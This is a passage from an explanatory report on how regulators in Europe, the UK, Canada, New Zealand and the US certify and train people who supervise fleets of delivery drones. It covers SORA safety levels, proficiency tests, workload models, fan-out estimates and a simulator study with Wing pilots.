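3. **Overall level.** A table combines the two results into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level). Ground risk 4 and air risk b give SAIL III. If the authority chose air class c, or rejected the parachute, the result would be SAIL IV.
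4. **Safety objectives.** The SAIL sets how strictly the company must meet each of 17 objectives. Six of them bear directly on the supervisor.

| Objective | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational procedures | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Crew training | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Coordination within the crew | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
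| Crew fit to operate | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Recovery from human error | Not required | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Human-machine interface | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Each grade is the lower of two ratings, one for the quality of a measure and one for the strength of the proof for it. An excellent training course therefore earns a low grade if the only proof is the company's own declaration.

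The strictest requirements in this example are for procedures, which must be simple at SAIL III. A procedure that makes the pilot take manual control of a normally automatic drone is graded only medium because, as EASA remarks, it may take "significant skill not to make things worse". A "land now" command meets the simplicity requirement much better than a manual takeover like the one Flytrex trains its pilots for. The company must prove in flight tests or realistic simulations that its contingency and emergency procedures work, and the authority or a body it designates validates the results.

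Training at the medium grade covers the rules, airspace, weather, navigation, human limitations, the drone itself, outside services such as satellite navigation, and the emergency plan. It must prepare the crew for normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The company keeps a syllabus and evidence that the training took place. The authority, or a body it designates, checks the crew's competence only at SAIL V and VI. At SAIL III the company can therefore train and assess its own supervisor, much as it could under Part 108.

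The coordination objective applies if other people take part in the flight, such as staff at the nest. They need assigned tasks, agreed phrases and training in working as a crew. For fitness, the company sets its own limits on duty and rest times and logs them. EASA suggests that it also consider breaks, workstation ergonomics and handover procedures. There is no fixed maximum like Part 108's 14-hour day, so a company could set either a sensible or a poor limit on time at the display.

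The interface objective is weak for a fleet. At SAIL III, the information and controls must be clear and must not confuse the crew, tire them unreasonably or lead them into errors. The drone's designer evaluates this by inspection or analysis and declares the result. At SAIL IV, the designer has to use demonstrations or simulations, and EASA verifies the design. SAIL VI is the first level at which the evaluation has to examine whether workload stays acceptable in normal and emergency situations, how well the emergency procedures work and whether the alarms need an order of priority.

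A supervisor with ten drones needs those last checks much more than a pilot with one. But SORA's ground-risk score depends on a drone's size and speed and the people under it, so ten drones get the same score as one. This makes sense for the people below, because SORA measures risk per flight hour and ten drones fly ten times as many hours, but less sense for the supervisor, who must divide the same attention among ten times as many possible faults.

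The company can also use flight hours as evidence for some objectives. For SAIL III, EASA asks for at least 3,000 hours without a loss of control. If losses of control happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one per 1,000 flight hours.

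With ten drones in the air, the company collects 3,000 flight hours in 300 hours of supervision, or less than eight working weeks for one person. At the highest loss-of-control rate compatible with the test, this supervisor would face one loss of control every 100 working hours. EASA requires the hours to cover the full range of the intended operation and to follow the approved procedures and training, so a company couldn't fly one drone at a time and then claim credit for ten. But a supervisor who rescued several drones would have the same clean record as one who never had to act, so the 3,000 hours are better evidence about the aircraft than about the supervisor.

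### What Europe demands when one pilot flies several aircraft

EASA lets a single SORA cover several simultaneous flights and sets no maximum number per pilot. It expects the operator to have a plan for keeping its own drones apart, because SORA does not yet calculate the risk of collision between drones. For drones that fly relative to one another, as in a light show, EASA recommends looking for common-mode failures, where one cause disables many aircraft at once. Delivery drones fly separate routes but share weather, software and satellite navigation. A satellite-navigation outage could give the supervisor ten emergencies in the same minute, so a delivery company would be wise to do this analysis too.

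If several pilots share the work, only one of them is in command of a flight at any time. In an m:N operation, the team would therefore have to record each change of command.

In practice, the authority decides how many drones one pilot may supervise. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, told a panel of regulators in July 2025 that the approval and the SORA determine the ratio, and that the expected workload, including contingencies, limits the flights, according to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025). He said one pilot typically has four drones, though some BVLOS operators have reached ten. The company in the example would therefore be asking for the top of this range, and would have to convince the authority that its supervisor could handle contingencies.

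Adding people doesn't always help. Hately said some operations became more confused when they went from one operator to two, because the roles were less clear. He also described an approved swarm-type show in which two pilots flew 600 drones with four observers and a project manager. The drones in such a show follow one programme, so we can infer little about deliveries from the ratio of 300 drones per pilot.

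The panel also discussed the out-of-the-loop problem, and the regulators concluded that highly automated systems should give the supervisor regular tasks to maintain awareness. The choice of how many drones each supervisor oversees therefore has to account for too little work as well as too much.

European law also defines "autonomous" more narrowly than the drone industry does. A flight counts as autonomous only if the remote pilot cannot intervene. A fleet whose supervisor can order a landing is therefore classed as automatic, even if the drones plan and fly every route themselves. Because the classification depends on whether the supervisor can intervene, the operator has reason to show that the supervisor can do so in practice.

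Case-by-case approval avoids the drawbacks of a fixed ratio, but two authorities may demand different evidence for the same fleet. Ley and Carnaroli (2026), in *How the World Is Addressing Human Factors in Drone Operations*, similarly complain that Europe leaves fitness to operate largely to member states and individual operators. They describe SORA as a tool for assessing risk rather than a standard for human performance. The SAIL III example supports this description, because the supervisor doesn't have to reach a set score on awareness, reaction time or any other measure.

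### The United Kingdom's competence levels

The UK kept the EU regulation after leaving and has since amended it. The British version of the annex, *UAS Operations in the ‘Open’ and ‘Specific’ Categories*, contained the same exam as the EU version for flying close to people, with 30 questions and a 75% pass mark.

For the specific category, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) introduced its own version of SORA in April 2025, along with four levels of remote pilot certificate. Level 1 covers flights within sight, and the higher levels cover increasingly demanding flights beyond it. Candidates take a theory exam and a practical assessment with a CAA-approved organisation. Many pilots still hold the older General VLOS Certificate, which also involves a theory exam and a flight test and is enough for simpler work within sight.

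The UK therefore requires someone outside the company to assess the pilot's practical skill, which SORA at SAIL III and the proposed Part 108 do not. This answers part of Pilot Institute's objection to Part 108. However, the levels depend mainly on the kind of flight, and a pilot who can manage one demanding flight out of sight may still lose track of ten easy ones. As in the EU, the operator's authorisation sets how many drones a pilot may supervise.

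British guidance also puts some responsibility for fitness on the individual. The CAA promotes IMSAFE, a checklist from crewed aviation that covers illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue, and eating and drinking. According to Ley and Carnaroli, UK guidance is that fatigued pilots should not operate. The checklist can stop a tired supervisor from starting a shift, but it won't detect a loss of attention later in the shift.

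### Canada's certificate and New Zealand's individual approvals

Canada's general rules let one pilot fly up to five drones at a time if the manufacturer designed the system for several aircraft and the pilot follows the manufacturer's instructions. Anyone who wants to fly more needs a special certificate from the regulator, Transport Canada. The limit is easy to understand and enforce, and a small operator doesn't have to argue for every extra drone. It is also crude, since five survey drones over an empty field and five delivery drones near a hospital helipad place very different demands on a supervisor.

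On 4 November 2025, Canada began allowing routine BVLOS flights, mainly in uncontrolled airspace and away from populated areas, without a special approval for each operation. The pilot needs a Level 1 Complex certificate, which requires at least 20 hours of ground instruction, an exam and a flight review with an examiner. The company needs an operator certificate. Critics of Part 108 want roughly this arrangement, in which the company and the individual each hold a certificate they could lose. At the regulators' panel, Craig Bloch-Hansen of Transport Canada said that the rules reflect the importance of human accountability even as the pilot's role changes. The department starts with research and special approvals, then standardises what has worked and writes it into regulation.

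New Zealand relies much more on individual approvals. An operator that wants to go beyond the basic rules applies for a certificate under Part 102 of the country's civil aviation rules. It submits a manual that describes its aircraft, procedures and staff, including its pilots' qualifications, and the regulator assesses the application as a whole. The country has no general fleet licence and no standard ratio of drones to pilots.

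New Zealand has moved cautiously so far. Scott Griffith of the country's Civil Aviation Authority told the panel that one person flies several aircraft mainly in light shows and agricultural spraying, as Aptima reports. Spraying operations use at most three drones per person, fly close to the ground and rarely go out of sight. Griffith also presented a proposed trial with two aircraft in controlled airspace. They would first share a route at different heights, then one would overtake the other, and finally they would fly in opposite directions. The regulator would allow more aircraft per person only after this trial. A trial like this produces evidence about how people cope before anyone sets a limit, but starting with two or three aircraft means it will take a while to reach the fleets that Wing already flies.

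### Whether the EU's AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions, avoid trusting them too much, and override or stop them. Article 14 does not directly bind drone makers, although its requirements seem to describe what a fleet supervisor needs.

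Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts products that already have their own safety regime from most of the Act, including Article 14 on human oversight. Annex I lists these regimes, which include the EU's basic aviation regulation so far as it concerns the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft and their remote-control equipment. Under Article 108, however, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules about AI that serves as a safety component. Any resulting duty would apply to drone makers through aviation law, and EASA would check compliance.

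The carve-out covers only the aircraft and its control equipment. If a company used AI to monitor and evaluate its supervisors' performance, for example by scoring their attention from eye-tracking data, that software could well count as a high-risk employment system under the Act.

In November 2025, EASA published a proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It divides AI into three levels. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, and the person can oversee and override the AI's actions. At Level 3, the AI decides and acts largely by itself. The proposal deals mainly with Levels 1 and 2. EASA asks developers to define who does what, to give users explanations they can follow in the time available, and to design the system so that users can monitor it and recover from errors.

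These demands suit a tool that recommends a new route and waits for the supervisor to accept it better than they suit a delivery fleet managed by exception, which is closer to Level 3. The proposal is also limited to AI that learns from data. A drone that follows hand-written rules for avoiding traffic can be just as hard to supervise, but it would fall under the ordinary requirements. The SORA interface objective therefore remains the more relevant requirement for European fleets for now, although it is mild at the lower SAILs.

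### How the national requirements compare

The table covers fleet operations and flights beyond the pilot's sight, not casual flying. "Fleet test" means a general requirement that someone show they can supervise several aircraft at once. Even without a general requirement, an authority can require this before it approves a particular company.

| Jurisdiction | Who holds a certificate or approval | Theory test | Practical test | Fleet test |
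|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, specific category | The operator holds the authorisation; pilots meet its conditions | Standard exam for standard scenarios; otherwise as the authorisation requires | Yes for standard scenarios; otherwise company training, with outside checks at SAIL V and VI | None |
| UK, specific category | Operator and remote pilot | Yes | Yes, by a CAA-approved organisation | None |
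| Canada, routine BVLOS | Operator and remote pilot | Yes, after at least 20 hours of instruction | Yes, a flight review | None; more than five drones needs a special certificate |
| New Zealand, Part 102 | Operator | As the operator's approval requires | As the operator's approval requires | None |
| US, Part 107 with a waiver | Remote pilot; the waiver sets the fleet's conditions | Yes, 60 questions | None | None |
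| US, Part 135 delivery | Air carrier and remote pilot | Part 107 test and company testing | Company competence checks, unless an exemption changes them | None |
| US, proposed Part 108 | Company only | No federal test | Five supervised hours on the model, but no federal test | None |

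## How supervisors are trained and tested

No country in the comparison above has a general rule requiring supervisors to prove they can watch several aircraft at once. Practical tests for drone pilots exist, and a new American one is fairly demanding, but they cover flying a single aircraft by hand, which some fleet supervisors rarely do and others can't do at all.

### Flying by hand, knowing the rules and supervising automation

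Flying by hand means controlling the aircraft's movements, for example to hold a hover in wind or land on a small pad. A Flytrex pilot may need this skill to take over a drone in trouble, but a Wing pilot has no joystick and so would have no direct use for it on shift.

A written exam can test reasonably well whether supervisors know the rules, including where the drones may fly, what weather stops them and who has to be told when something goes wrong.

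Supervising automation is hard to define precisely. It includes scanning the display, judging alerts, choosing among a few commands and handing aircraft over to colleagues, all of which depend on timing and on what else is happening. A supervisor may know that high winds call for a pause but miss the weather report because a drone has just lost its link.

### Flight lanes and the PROPS Test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed a set of flight lanes to measure how precisely a person can fly a drone. Each lane is a row of stands holding buckets, and each bucket has a green ring inside as a target. The pilot flies set manoeuvres around the stands and photographs the targets in order. A photograph counts only if it shows the whole ring, so the drone must be in nearly the right place with its camera pointing straight into the bucket.

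NIST's drone tests help emergency services choose drones and then credential the people who fly them, according to HSToday, a homeland-security news site. *Standard Test Methods for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* includes open lanes, where the pilot can see the drone, obstructed lanes, where the pilot can't, and a search through a labyrinth of rooms with one-metre clearances. The tests are voluntary. According to Burgett and Dees, in *Quantifying a Scoring Limitation of a Federal UAS Flight Proficiency Exam*, the Airborne Public Safety Association used them to create the only nationally recognized certificate of drone-flying skill.

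The PROPS Test (Pilot Readiness and Operational Proficiency Standardized Test) builds the basic NIST exam into a much longer one. It appears in the National Academies' *UAS Flight Proficiency Examination* (2026), a voluntary guide for state transportation departments, which use drones for jobs such as bridge inspection. The guide recommends three levels of certificate:

- **Level 1** works like a learner's permit. The pilot needs a Part 107 certificate and a pass in the basic NIST exam, which they can take in a simulator.
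- **Level 2** covers simple missions away from obstacles. The pilot must pass the PROPS Test and have at least 20 hours on the same aircraft.
- **Level 3** covers hazardous missions, such as flights close to a bridge. The pilot needs at least 40 hours and has to meet a higher standard in the test.

Pilots should requalify every 24 months and need a separate credential for each aircraft they fly. The test has four parts. In the first two, an examiner asks questions about mission planning and about the particular drone. The third is an untimed check ride, which includes these tasks:

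- The examiner covers the controller's display with something like a sticky note, and the candidate flies a short course without telemetry or video.
- The candidate turns their back on the drone and flies it using only the display.
- The examiner moves the drone to an unknown spot and hands over control. The candidate has to bring it back, once with the map and video and once by eye.
- The candidate starts an automatic return from 200 feet up and 500 feet away, then takes manual control and lands, as if a crane had moved into the drone's path.

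The last part is the timed NIST exam, which the candidate passes by photographing at least 32 of 40 targets within ten minutes. The drone should stay within three feet of the required height or distance, and three of its four landing struts should touch down within 24 inches of the pad's centre. At Level 3, cubes over two of the stands make the course harder.

The crane task comes closest to supervision, because a person has to stop the automation from making a mistake. But the candidate knows about the crane before take-off and has been told to take over, so the task tests whether they can override the automation. It doesn't test whether they would notice the need to, which is harder. Flying with one's back turned also resembles work in a control room, though the candidate flies only one drone and has full manual control.

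The National Academies left two topics out of the practical test because they would burden the departments too much. One is the effect of wind with and without satellite navigation, and the other is recovery from a failed flight mode, which is difficult to stage on many off-the-shelf drones. The examiner can only ask questions about such failures. A fleet simulator could stage both topics safely.

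### What the training standards reward

The PROPS Test takes its grades from F3266, a guide to training remote pilots published by the standards body ASTM International. An examiner scores the candidate's performance of a task from 1 to 4 and their understanding of it from a to d. A separate scale, from A to D, covers knowledge of a subject such as weather.

The minimum rating for most flying tasks is 3b. The 3 means the candidate can do the whole task with only a spot check afterwards, and the b means they know the steps. At c, the candidate also knows when and why to do the task, and at d they can predict, isolate and resolve problems with it.

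This minimum is too low for a fleet supervisor because it doesn't require the candidate to know when to pause the fleet. A fleet version of the scale should probably start at c, and at d for emergencies.

The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 23665 covers training for people involved in drone operations generally, while F3266 concentrates on the remote pilot in command.

| Test | Flying by hand | Knowing the rules | Supervising automation |
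|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107 knowledge test | No | Yes | No |
| NIST flight lanes | Yes | No | No |
| PROPS Test | Yes | Yes | A little, with one aircraft |

### What the FAA has learned about crews

The FAA has been trying for some years to work out what people need to know for commercial drone work beyond Part 107. *Annotated Bibliography (1990–2019)* (Torrence, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) collects three decades of literature on the relevant knowledge, skills and tests. The agency then surveyed people in the field, and *UAS Air Carrier Operations Survey* (Williams, Hu and Mofle, 2023) reports their answers about crews.

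A survey drew 173 eligible respondents, mostly pilots, managers and instructors. About 85% of those asked said their organization required a minimum of one or two people for a flight. The second person, if there was one, was usually a visual observer. Most of those asked about future air carrier flights expected a crew of one to three.

These answers provide little information about fleets. The most common maximum was one drone per pilot, and only 27 respondents worked for organizations that made deliveries or planned to. The researchers also forgot to ask which crew members respondents had in mind for air carrier flights, so a crew of two could mean a supervisor and a mechanic, or two supervisors.

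The survey is more useful for showing how much drone jobs vary. An earlier review by the same programme found two dozen possible crew positions, including launch specialists, communications operators and a meteorologist for storm chasing. Williams and colleagues conclude that different operations may need different training and certificates. They also suggest that where automation does most of the flying, a remote pilot may not need the same training as the pilot in command. Both points fit the idea of a specialized course for supervisors, but they don't establish what it should cover.

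### The A26 project

The FAA commissioned a more direct study, A26, from ASSURE. *Establish Recommendations for Pilot Certification Requirements for Multi-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Oehlschlager, 2021) describes its goal as standardizing pilot training and certification and making it easier for pilots to move between aircraft. The plan was to review the literature, analyse the supervisor's tasks, model the workload on a computer and then check the results with people in a simulation.

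ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reports that the team dropped that last step in September 2021, partly because the modelling had grown and partly because no suitable system was available.

The researchers started the review with about 200 papers and kept about 100. Most described simulator experiments with human participants and two to twenty vehicles, often on surveillance or search missions. None was a field study of the kinds of missions companies plan to fly. The experimenters relied heavily on participants' ratings of their own workload, trust and awareness, and very few measured safety outcomes such as collisions or airspace violations.

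The review named training and crew roles as gaps. The review team says designers must consider the whole organization and decide whether one supervisor is in charge or a larger crew shares the work. It also says that more automated systems reduce the need for training courses lasting weeks or months, and that researchers should study what ordinary citizens would need to learn. Industry experts told the team that supervisors might have only a high school education.

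The remark about shorter courses is a doubtful guide to policy. Automation removes the need to teach manual flying skills, but it leaves supervisors to handle the rare cases the software can't, and those are hard to learn on the job. ASSURE itself lists the training needed for unscheduled events as an open question.

#### The ways a supervisor can fail

The team next worked out what a supervisor does in two imagined operations. In one, a single person watched up to 100 delivery drones, and in the other, up to 11 drones lit and monitored a controlled fire along a ridge. For the delivery case, they divided each task into acquiring information, assessing it, deciding and acting, then listed how each step could go wrong.

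Researchers found 78 possible causes of decision errors. Of the 18 that involved automation, four were hardware or software failures and 14 came from human biases, such as trusting the automation too much or misunderstanding it. The researchers suggest training or a more transparent decision aid to address these biases.

The analysis listed more possible errors of decision and skill than of perception or knowledge. ASSURE concludes that memorizing facts the job doesn't require may matter less than learning to recognize and evaluate critical situations. This is probably the project's most useful advice for course designers, and a good argument against relying on the Part 107 test. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers counted the ways something could go wrong without estimating how often each would happen, and perception errors could still do more damage if they happen more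 often.

Training was one of nine kinds of remedy in the analysis. The others included better displays, more drone autonomy and careful selection of staff. The analysis found that all nine might help with every class of hazard, so a company can't use it to decide whether to spend money on a longer course or a better screen.

#### The workload models

The team modeled workload with IMPRINT Pro, a US Army program that simulates a person working through a network of tasks. The program normally adds the same workload for every extra drone. The researchers thought this was unrealistic for someone scanning a display, so they used a logarithmic curve, on which going from 10 drones to 20 adds as much workload as going from 50 to 100. They had no good data on people watching large fleets and borrowed the idea from research on visual search.

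The researchers ran the model of normal deliveries 8,875 times. Workload rose with the number of drones and with the number launched at once, though many of the effects were small. The length of shifts and breaks made no significant difference, but the basic model leaves out any decline in the supervisor's performance over time, so this result doesn't justify long shifts. In a separate set of runs simulating supervisors who had slept badly, the effect on workload was negligible. The researchers say they would need to look at speed and accuracy to see the effects of tiredness.

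Another 11,700 runs added a lost control link, a mid-air collision or an airspace emergency. The procedure for dealing with the event mattered most. In the best case, the supervisor immediately passed the affected drones to a specialist, the "UE Supervisor" (for "unexpected event"), and workload barely rose. In the worst case, the supervisor dealt with the event while still responsible for the other drones. Workload then rose more for a lost link or a collision, but fell in an airspace emergency because grounded drones no longer needed watching.

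These results suggest that handover is an essential skill and that there are two different jobs, which need different training. But the team didn't model the specialist's work, and it lists handovers among the things that still need modelling. The best case looks easy partly because the specialist does the difficult work, which the model leaves out.

Such specialists could be busy. The industry experts expected each drone to have about one unexpected event a week and to handle most of these events itself. A company with 2,000 drones would have nearly 300 events a day. Even if only one in twenty needed a person, the specialists would deal with about 14 a day, while an ordinary supervisor might go weeks without practice.

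ASSURE also calls for a "Watch Supervisor", who would monitor the other supervisors and step in when their attention slips. In the models, a distracted supervisor has a lower workload because they have stopped doing part of the job. A company that judged its staff by workload alone could therefore mistake inattention for spare capacity.

The project reported findings and gaps but did not list skills, hours or exam standards. An earlier ASSURE study, *A10*, had recommended four pilot procedures and 46 operational ones for a single fixed-wing aircraft flying beyond line of sight. For fleets, the A26 team's main recommendation is to verify the models in realistic trials with real aircraft and properly trained supervisors. Two of its members, Adams and Sanchez, later studied Wing's pilots in a simulator, a step toward such trials.

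### Company courses and an example of a fleet test

Companies train their supervisors, but researchers can find it hard to publish what the courses contain. Oehlschlager notes that Oregon State University signed a non-disclosure agreement with Wing for A26, which kept proprietary information out of the reports. The researchers had to present what they learned as a description of a generic delivery company.

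A practical test for supervisors wouldn't be especially hard to design. In one hypothetical example, not taken from any regulator or company, the candidate spends an hour supervising 20 simulated drones at the company's normal console, without knowing what will happen or when.

| Minute | Event | Correct response | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A colleague hands over the fleet; one drone has an unusually low battery | Accept the fleet and find out about open problems | Identify the drone within 60 seconds |
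| 9 | A helicopter appears on the map but will stay clear | Keep watching | Give no command |
| 17 | One drone loses its link and starts its programmed return | Check the return and alert the specialist | Report the right drone within 30 seconds |
| 43 | A new weather report shows wind above the limit, with no alert | Pause departures | Pause within 60 seconds |
| 44 | Another drone reports a navigation fault | Order that drone to land, if the procedure requires it | Choose the right drone and still notice the wind |
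| 55 | The shift ends | Hand over the fleet | The colleague can name every open problem |

The long quiet period before minute 43 is meant to induce the out-of-the-loop problem. The two events that follow overlap, a case the A26 models excluded. The helicopter is included to identify candidates who pause the fleet whenever they are unsure.

The time limits are placeholders. For a real test, designers should set them according to how quickly each problem becomes dangerous for that aircraft in that airspace. A candidate who lands the wrong drone or overlooks the wind should fail, whatever the rest of their score.

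One session would still be weak evidence, because luck plays a large part when there are only a few events. Suppose a longer version had ten independent events and a pass mark of nine. A candidate who handles each event correctly with probability p passes with probability

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.

A good supervisor with p = 0.95 would pass 91% of the time. A mediocre one with p = 0.8 would pass 38% of the time, which is far too often. With 20 events and a pass mark of 18, the good supervisor would pass 92% of the time and the mediocre one 21%. Spreading the test over several sessions with different events would therefore be sensible.

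Supervisors could repeat a shorter version every six months, and whenever the company changes the display or gives them more drones. Six months is a guess, but the 24 months recommended for PROPS seems long for emergencies that a supervisor may never face in ordinary work.

### Whether training or flying experience helps

Experience flying drones by hand could help or hinder a supervisor. Former pilots know how wind drains a battery and how a struggling aircraft behaves, which could help them interpret a display. They may also be used to giving one aircraft their full attention, which is a bad habit when supervising 20.

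Participants in the experiments that ASSURE reviewed generally had no remote pilot certificate and no aviation background, so there was little opportunity to compare pilots with non-pilots. Only a few studies measured abilities such as working memory, spatial skill or control of attention. The team found no literature that could show which aptitudes matter for supervising several drones, and no validated measure of multitasking for the job. In the A26 models, the researchers varied factors such as fleet size, shifts, events and sleep, but not the level of training.

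No experiment appears to have tested whether any certificate, including the Part 107 test, the NIST lanes and the PROPS Test, predicts how well a person supervises a fleet, though they may well do so to some degree. Nobody has shown that five supervised hours under the proposed Part 108 would be enough either.

In a simple experiment, researchers could give certificate holders and other recruits the same short course on a fleet console, then compare their responses to the same events. Finding enough people would be harder. If 70% of one group and 85% of the other handled a single critical event correctly, the study would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing each person on more events would reduce that number. Certificate holders are easy to recruit in the United States, but experienced fleet supervisors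 are not, so companies would probably have to pool their staff and agree on a common test.

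## How many aircraft one person can supervise

European authorities have typically approved four drones per pilot, while the FAA let Wing try 50 inside restricted areas. Most of that difference comes from how much attention each aircraft needs, which is also the basis of the oldest method for estimating a limit.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the estimated number of vehicles one person can handle. Robotics researchers devised it for ground robots and based it on two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can operate acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to prepare it to operate alone again.

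Suppose a supervisor spends IT on one drone and then leaves it for NT. Before that drone needs attention again, the supervisor has time for NT/IT others. Counting the first drone as well gives

FO = NT/IT + 1.

If a drone can fly on its own for 120 seconds and each interaction takes 10 seconds, the supervisor can attend to 12 other drones in that time, so the fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) is 13.

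Thirteen drones is the upper limit and would make a poor staffing plan. At 10 seconds each, they take 130 seconds, which is exactly one full cycle and leaves the supervisor no free time. A company that wanted to keep a third of the supervisor's time free would assign at most eight drones.

The formula also leaves out waiting. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied the supervision of military drones, pointed out that a vehicle often needs help for a while before it gets any. The supervisor may still be working out what to do, may be busy with another drone, or may not have noticed the problem. If WT is the total waiting time per interaction, the formula becomes

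FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

Adding a 20-second wait lengthens each interaction from 10 seconds to 30. The supervisor then has time for only four other drones, so the fan-out drops from 13 drones to 5.

A better display could shorten the waiting time. If late noticing accounts for 15 of the 20 seconds of waiting and a clearer alert removes it, IT + WT falls to 15 seconds and the fan-out rises to 9, with no change in how fast the supervisor solves problems or how capable the drones are.

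The waiting term makes the formula harder to use, because the length of the queue depends on the number of drones. A company can't measure the waiting time with four drones and then use it to calculate whether twelve would be safe. It has to simulate or test the larger fleet.

### Aircraft that rarely need help

Fan-out works best when vehicles need attention often and at fairly regular intervals. A delivery drone may complete hundreds of flights without needing a person. If each drone needs one minute of help every 100 flight hours, the neglect time is 360,000 seconds, the interaction time is 60 seconds, and the fan-out is 6,001, which should not be taken as a staffing recommendation.

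The arithmetic is correct, but several of the assumptions behind it no longer hold. One is that all of the supervisor's work concerns individual aircraft. Wing's supervisors also monitor crewed traffic and the weather, and following a helicopter on the map takes about as long with a hundred drones in the air as with ten. Some commands can also take the same effort whatever the size of the fleet, such as pausing all departures.

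Another assumption is that NT, IT and WT are stable. An operator who helps a drone every two minutes stays in practice and knows roughly what the fleet is doing. After three uneventful hours, the same operator may respond much more slowly because of the out-of-the-loop problem. The fan-out is so large because problems are rare, but that rarity also makes each response slower. Averages also hide simultaneous failures, such as a satellite-navigation fault that affects every drone.

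A time budget is more useful for this kind of work. Let U be the largest share of time that the supervisor should be busy, and F the share that fleet-wide tasks take up. If each drone needs t seconds of attention every T seconds on average, then the largest fleet is

N = (U − F) × T/t.

Suppose a supervisor can be busy at most 80% of the time and spends 50% watching traffic and weather, leaving 30% for individual drones. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention per flight hour, the supervisor can handle 36. If each needs 30 seconds every ten flight hours, the result is 360, and average workload is no longer the real constraint. A company would then have to work out what happens in the worst ten minutes of the year, which neither formula predicts.

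### The Oregon State University–Wing experiment

The most relevant test of a large delivery fleet is the simulator study that Adams and colleagues ran with Wing's pilots. Seven took part, but the researchers discarded one pilot's results because the simulator was set up incorrectly. The other six were men with an average age of 36 and between one month and four and a half years of experience in the job. They used Wing's normal interface in a Wing training building and supervised a simulated area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas–Fort Worth, which was larger than the area they usually supervised.

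Each pilot worked two 60-minute sessions on the same day, with at least 90 minutes between them. In the first session, three pilots had 10 nests and three had 24, all with a target of 25–30 drones in the air. In the second, all six had 24 nests and a target of 80–100 drones.

Every session had six ten-minute blocks in the same order. Normal operations alternated with one crewed aircraft near the drones, then two, and finally bad weather. The traffic map showed real aircraft live, and Wing staff used a script to add simulated ones. Pilots were told to pause departures if a crewed aircraft was below a set altitude and either inside a circle on the map or heading for it. Only the weather required a pause, with high winds in the first session and low cloud in the second.

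| | 10 nests, small fleet | 24 nests, small fleet | 24 nests, large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload from body sensors (0–100) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers on awareness | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Wrong answers | 4 of 54 | 4 of 54 | 4 of 108 |

The large fleet fell short of its target, averaging 90 drones in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, and the researchers couldn't work out why. The second-week average was still twice the size of the small fleets.

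Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions and never came near the overload threshold of 60. With two crewed aircraft on the map, workload rose more for the large fleet, mostly in the later minutes. The extra rise was statistically reliable but very small.

Fleet size may have mattered so little because the pilots were mostly supervising the airspace, which contained much the same crewed traffic however many drones Wing had in it. Eye tracking showed that about half of their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, were on the traffic map, and only a fifth were on the Wing screen that showed the drones. With the large fleet, the traffic map's share rose to 54%. The pilots also clicked, zoomed and looked things up less often, averaging 206 such actions per session compared with 263 for the small fleets.

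### Whether the result overturns the older view

Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse. This is too strong, partly because fan-out theory would also have predicted that workload would stay flat in their simulator. Fan-out is low when vehicles need frequent attention and very high when they need almost none, and no event in the simulator required a pilot to help a particular drone.

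The experiment does count against a cruder idea, that every extra drone adds the same amount of work. For their own predictions in IMPRINT Pro, the researchers used the A26 project's logarithmic curve instead:

w = a(1 + r ln n),

where w is the monitoring workload, a is the workload for one drone, n is the number of drones and r, which the team set to 0.5, controls how quickly the workload grows. Going from 30 drones to 76 then adds about 17% to the monitoring workload, instead of multiplying it by two and a half.

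Even this gentler model predicted far too much workload. Its averages were 78 for the small fleets and 92 for the large one, both well into overload, while the body sensors gave about 29. The researchers blame the limits of the modelling tool and the lack of good models for this kind of work. But the disagreement is also a reason to be careful with the sensor scores, because the team had trained and validated its sensor algorithm on IMPRINT Pro models of other tasks. It is fairly safe to compare sensor scores with each other, but less safe to conclude from a score of 29 that a supervisor has half their capacity to spare.

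#### The order of the sessions

All six pilots supervised the large fleet second, after they had practised and learned what kinds of events to expect. Many said the start of the first session felt harder because they didn't know what was coming. They rated their workload lower with the large fleet, which getting used to the experiment would explain much better than adding 45 drones would. Practice could therefore have hidden a real increase in workload. Giving half the pilots the large fleet first would have largely solved this problem without adding any sessions.

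#### What the awareness scores measure

The questions were easy to get right by default, which makes the scores of 92.6% and 96.3% less impressive than they look. Each pilot answered 18 questions per session. Twelve were the prediction questions, and "no" was an acceptable answer in every block except the weather block. For the other six, pilots had to identify the most erratic aircraft, but in four of the blocks any aircraft on the map counted as correct.

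A pilot who noticed none of the events, read out a random tail number and always said "no" would therefore have got at least 14 of the 18 right, or 78%. To judge what the pilots knew, it is fairer to compare their 93% with 78% than with zero.

The errors also clustered around the one event that required action. In the first session, four of the six pilots got the first weather question wrong, more than two minutes after the new report appeared. Three of them also got the next question wrong, more than five minutes after the report. The researchers attributed these errors to pilots who hadn't noticed the report and paused. The pilots did much better in the second session, but by then they knew that bad weather might come. After the first two pilots, the researchers had also begun telling pilots when to expect a weather update.

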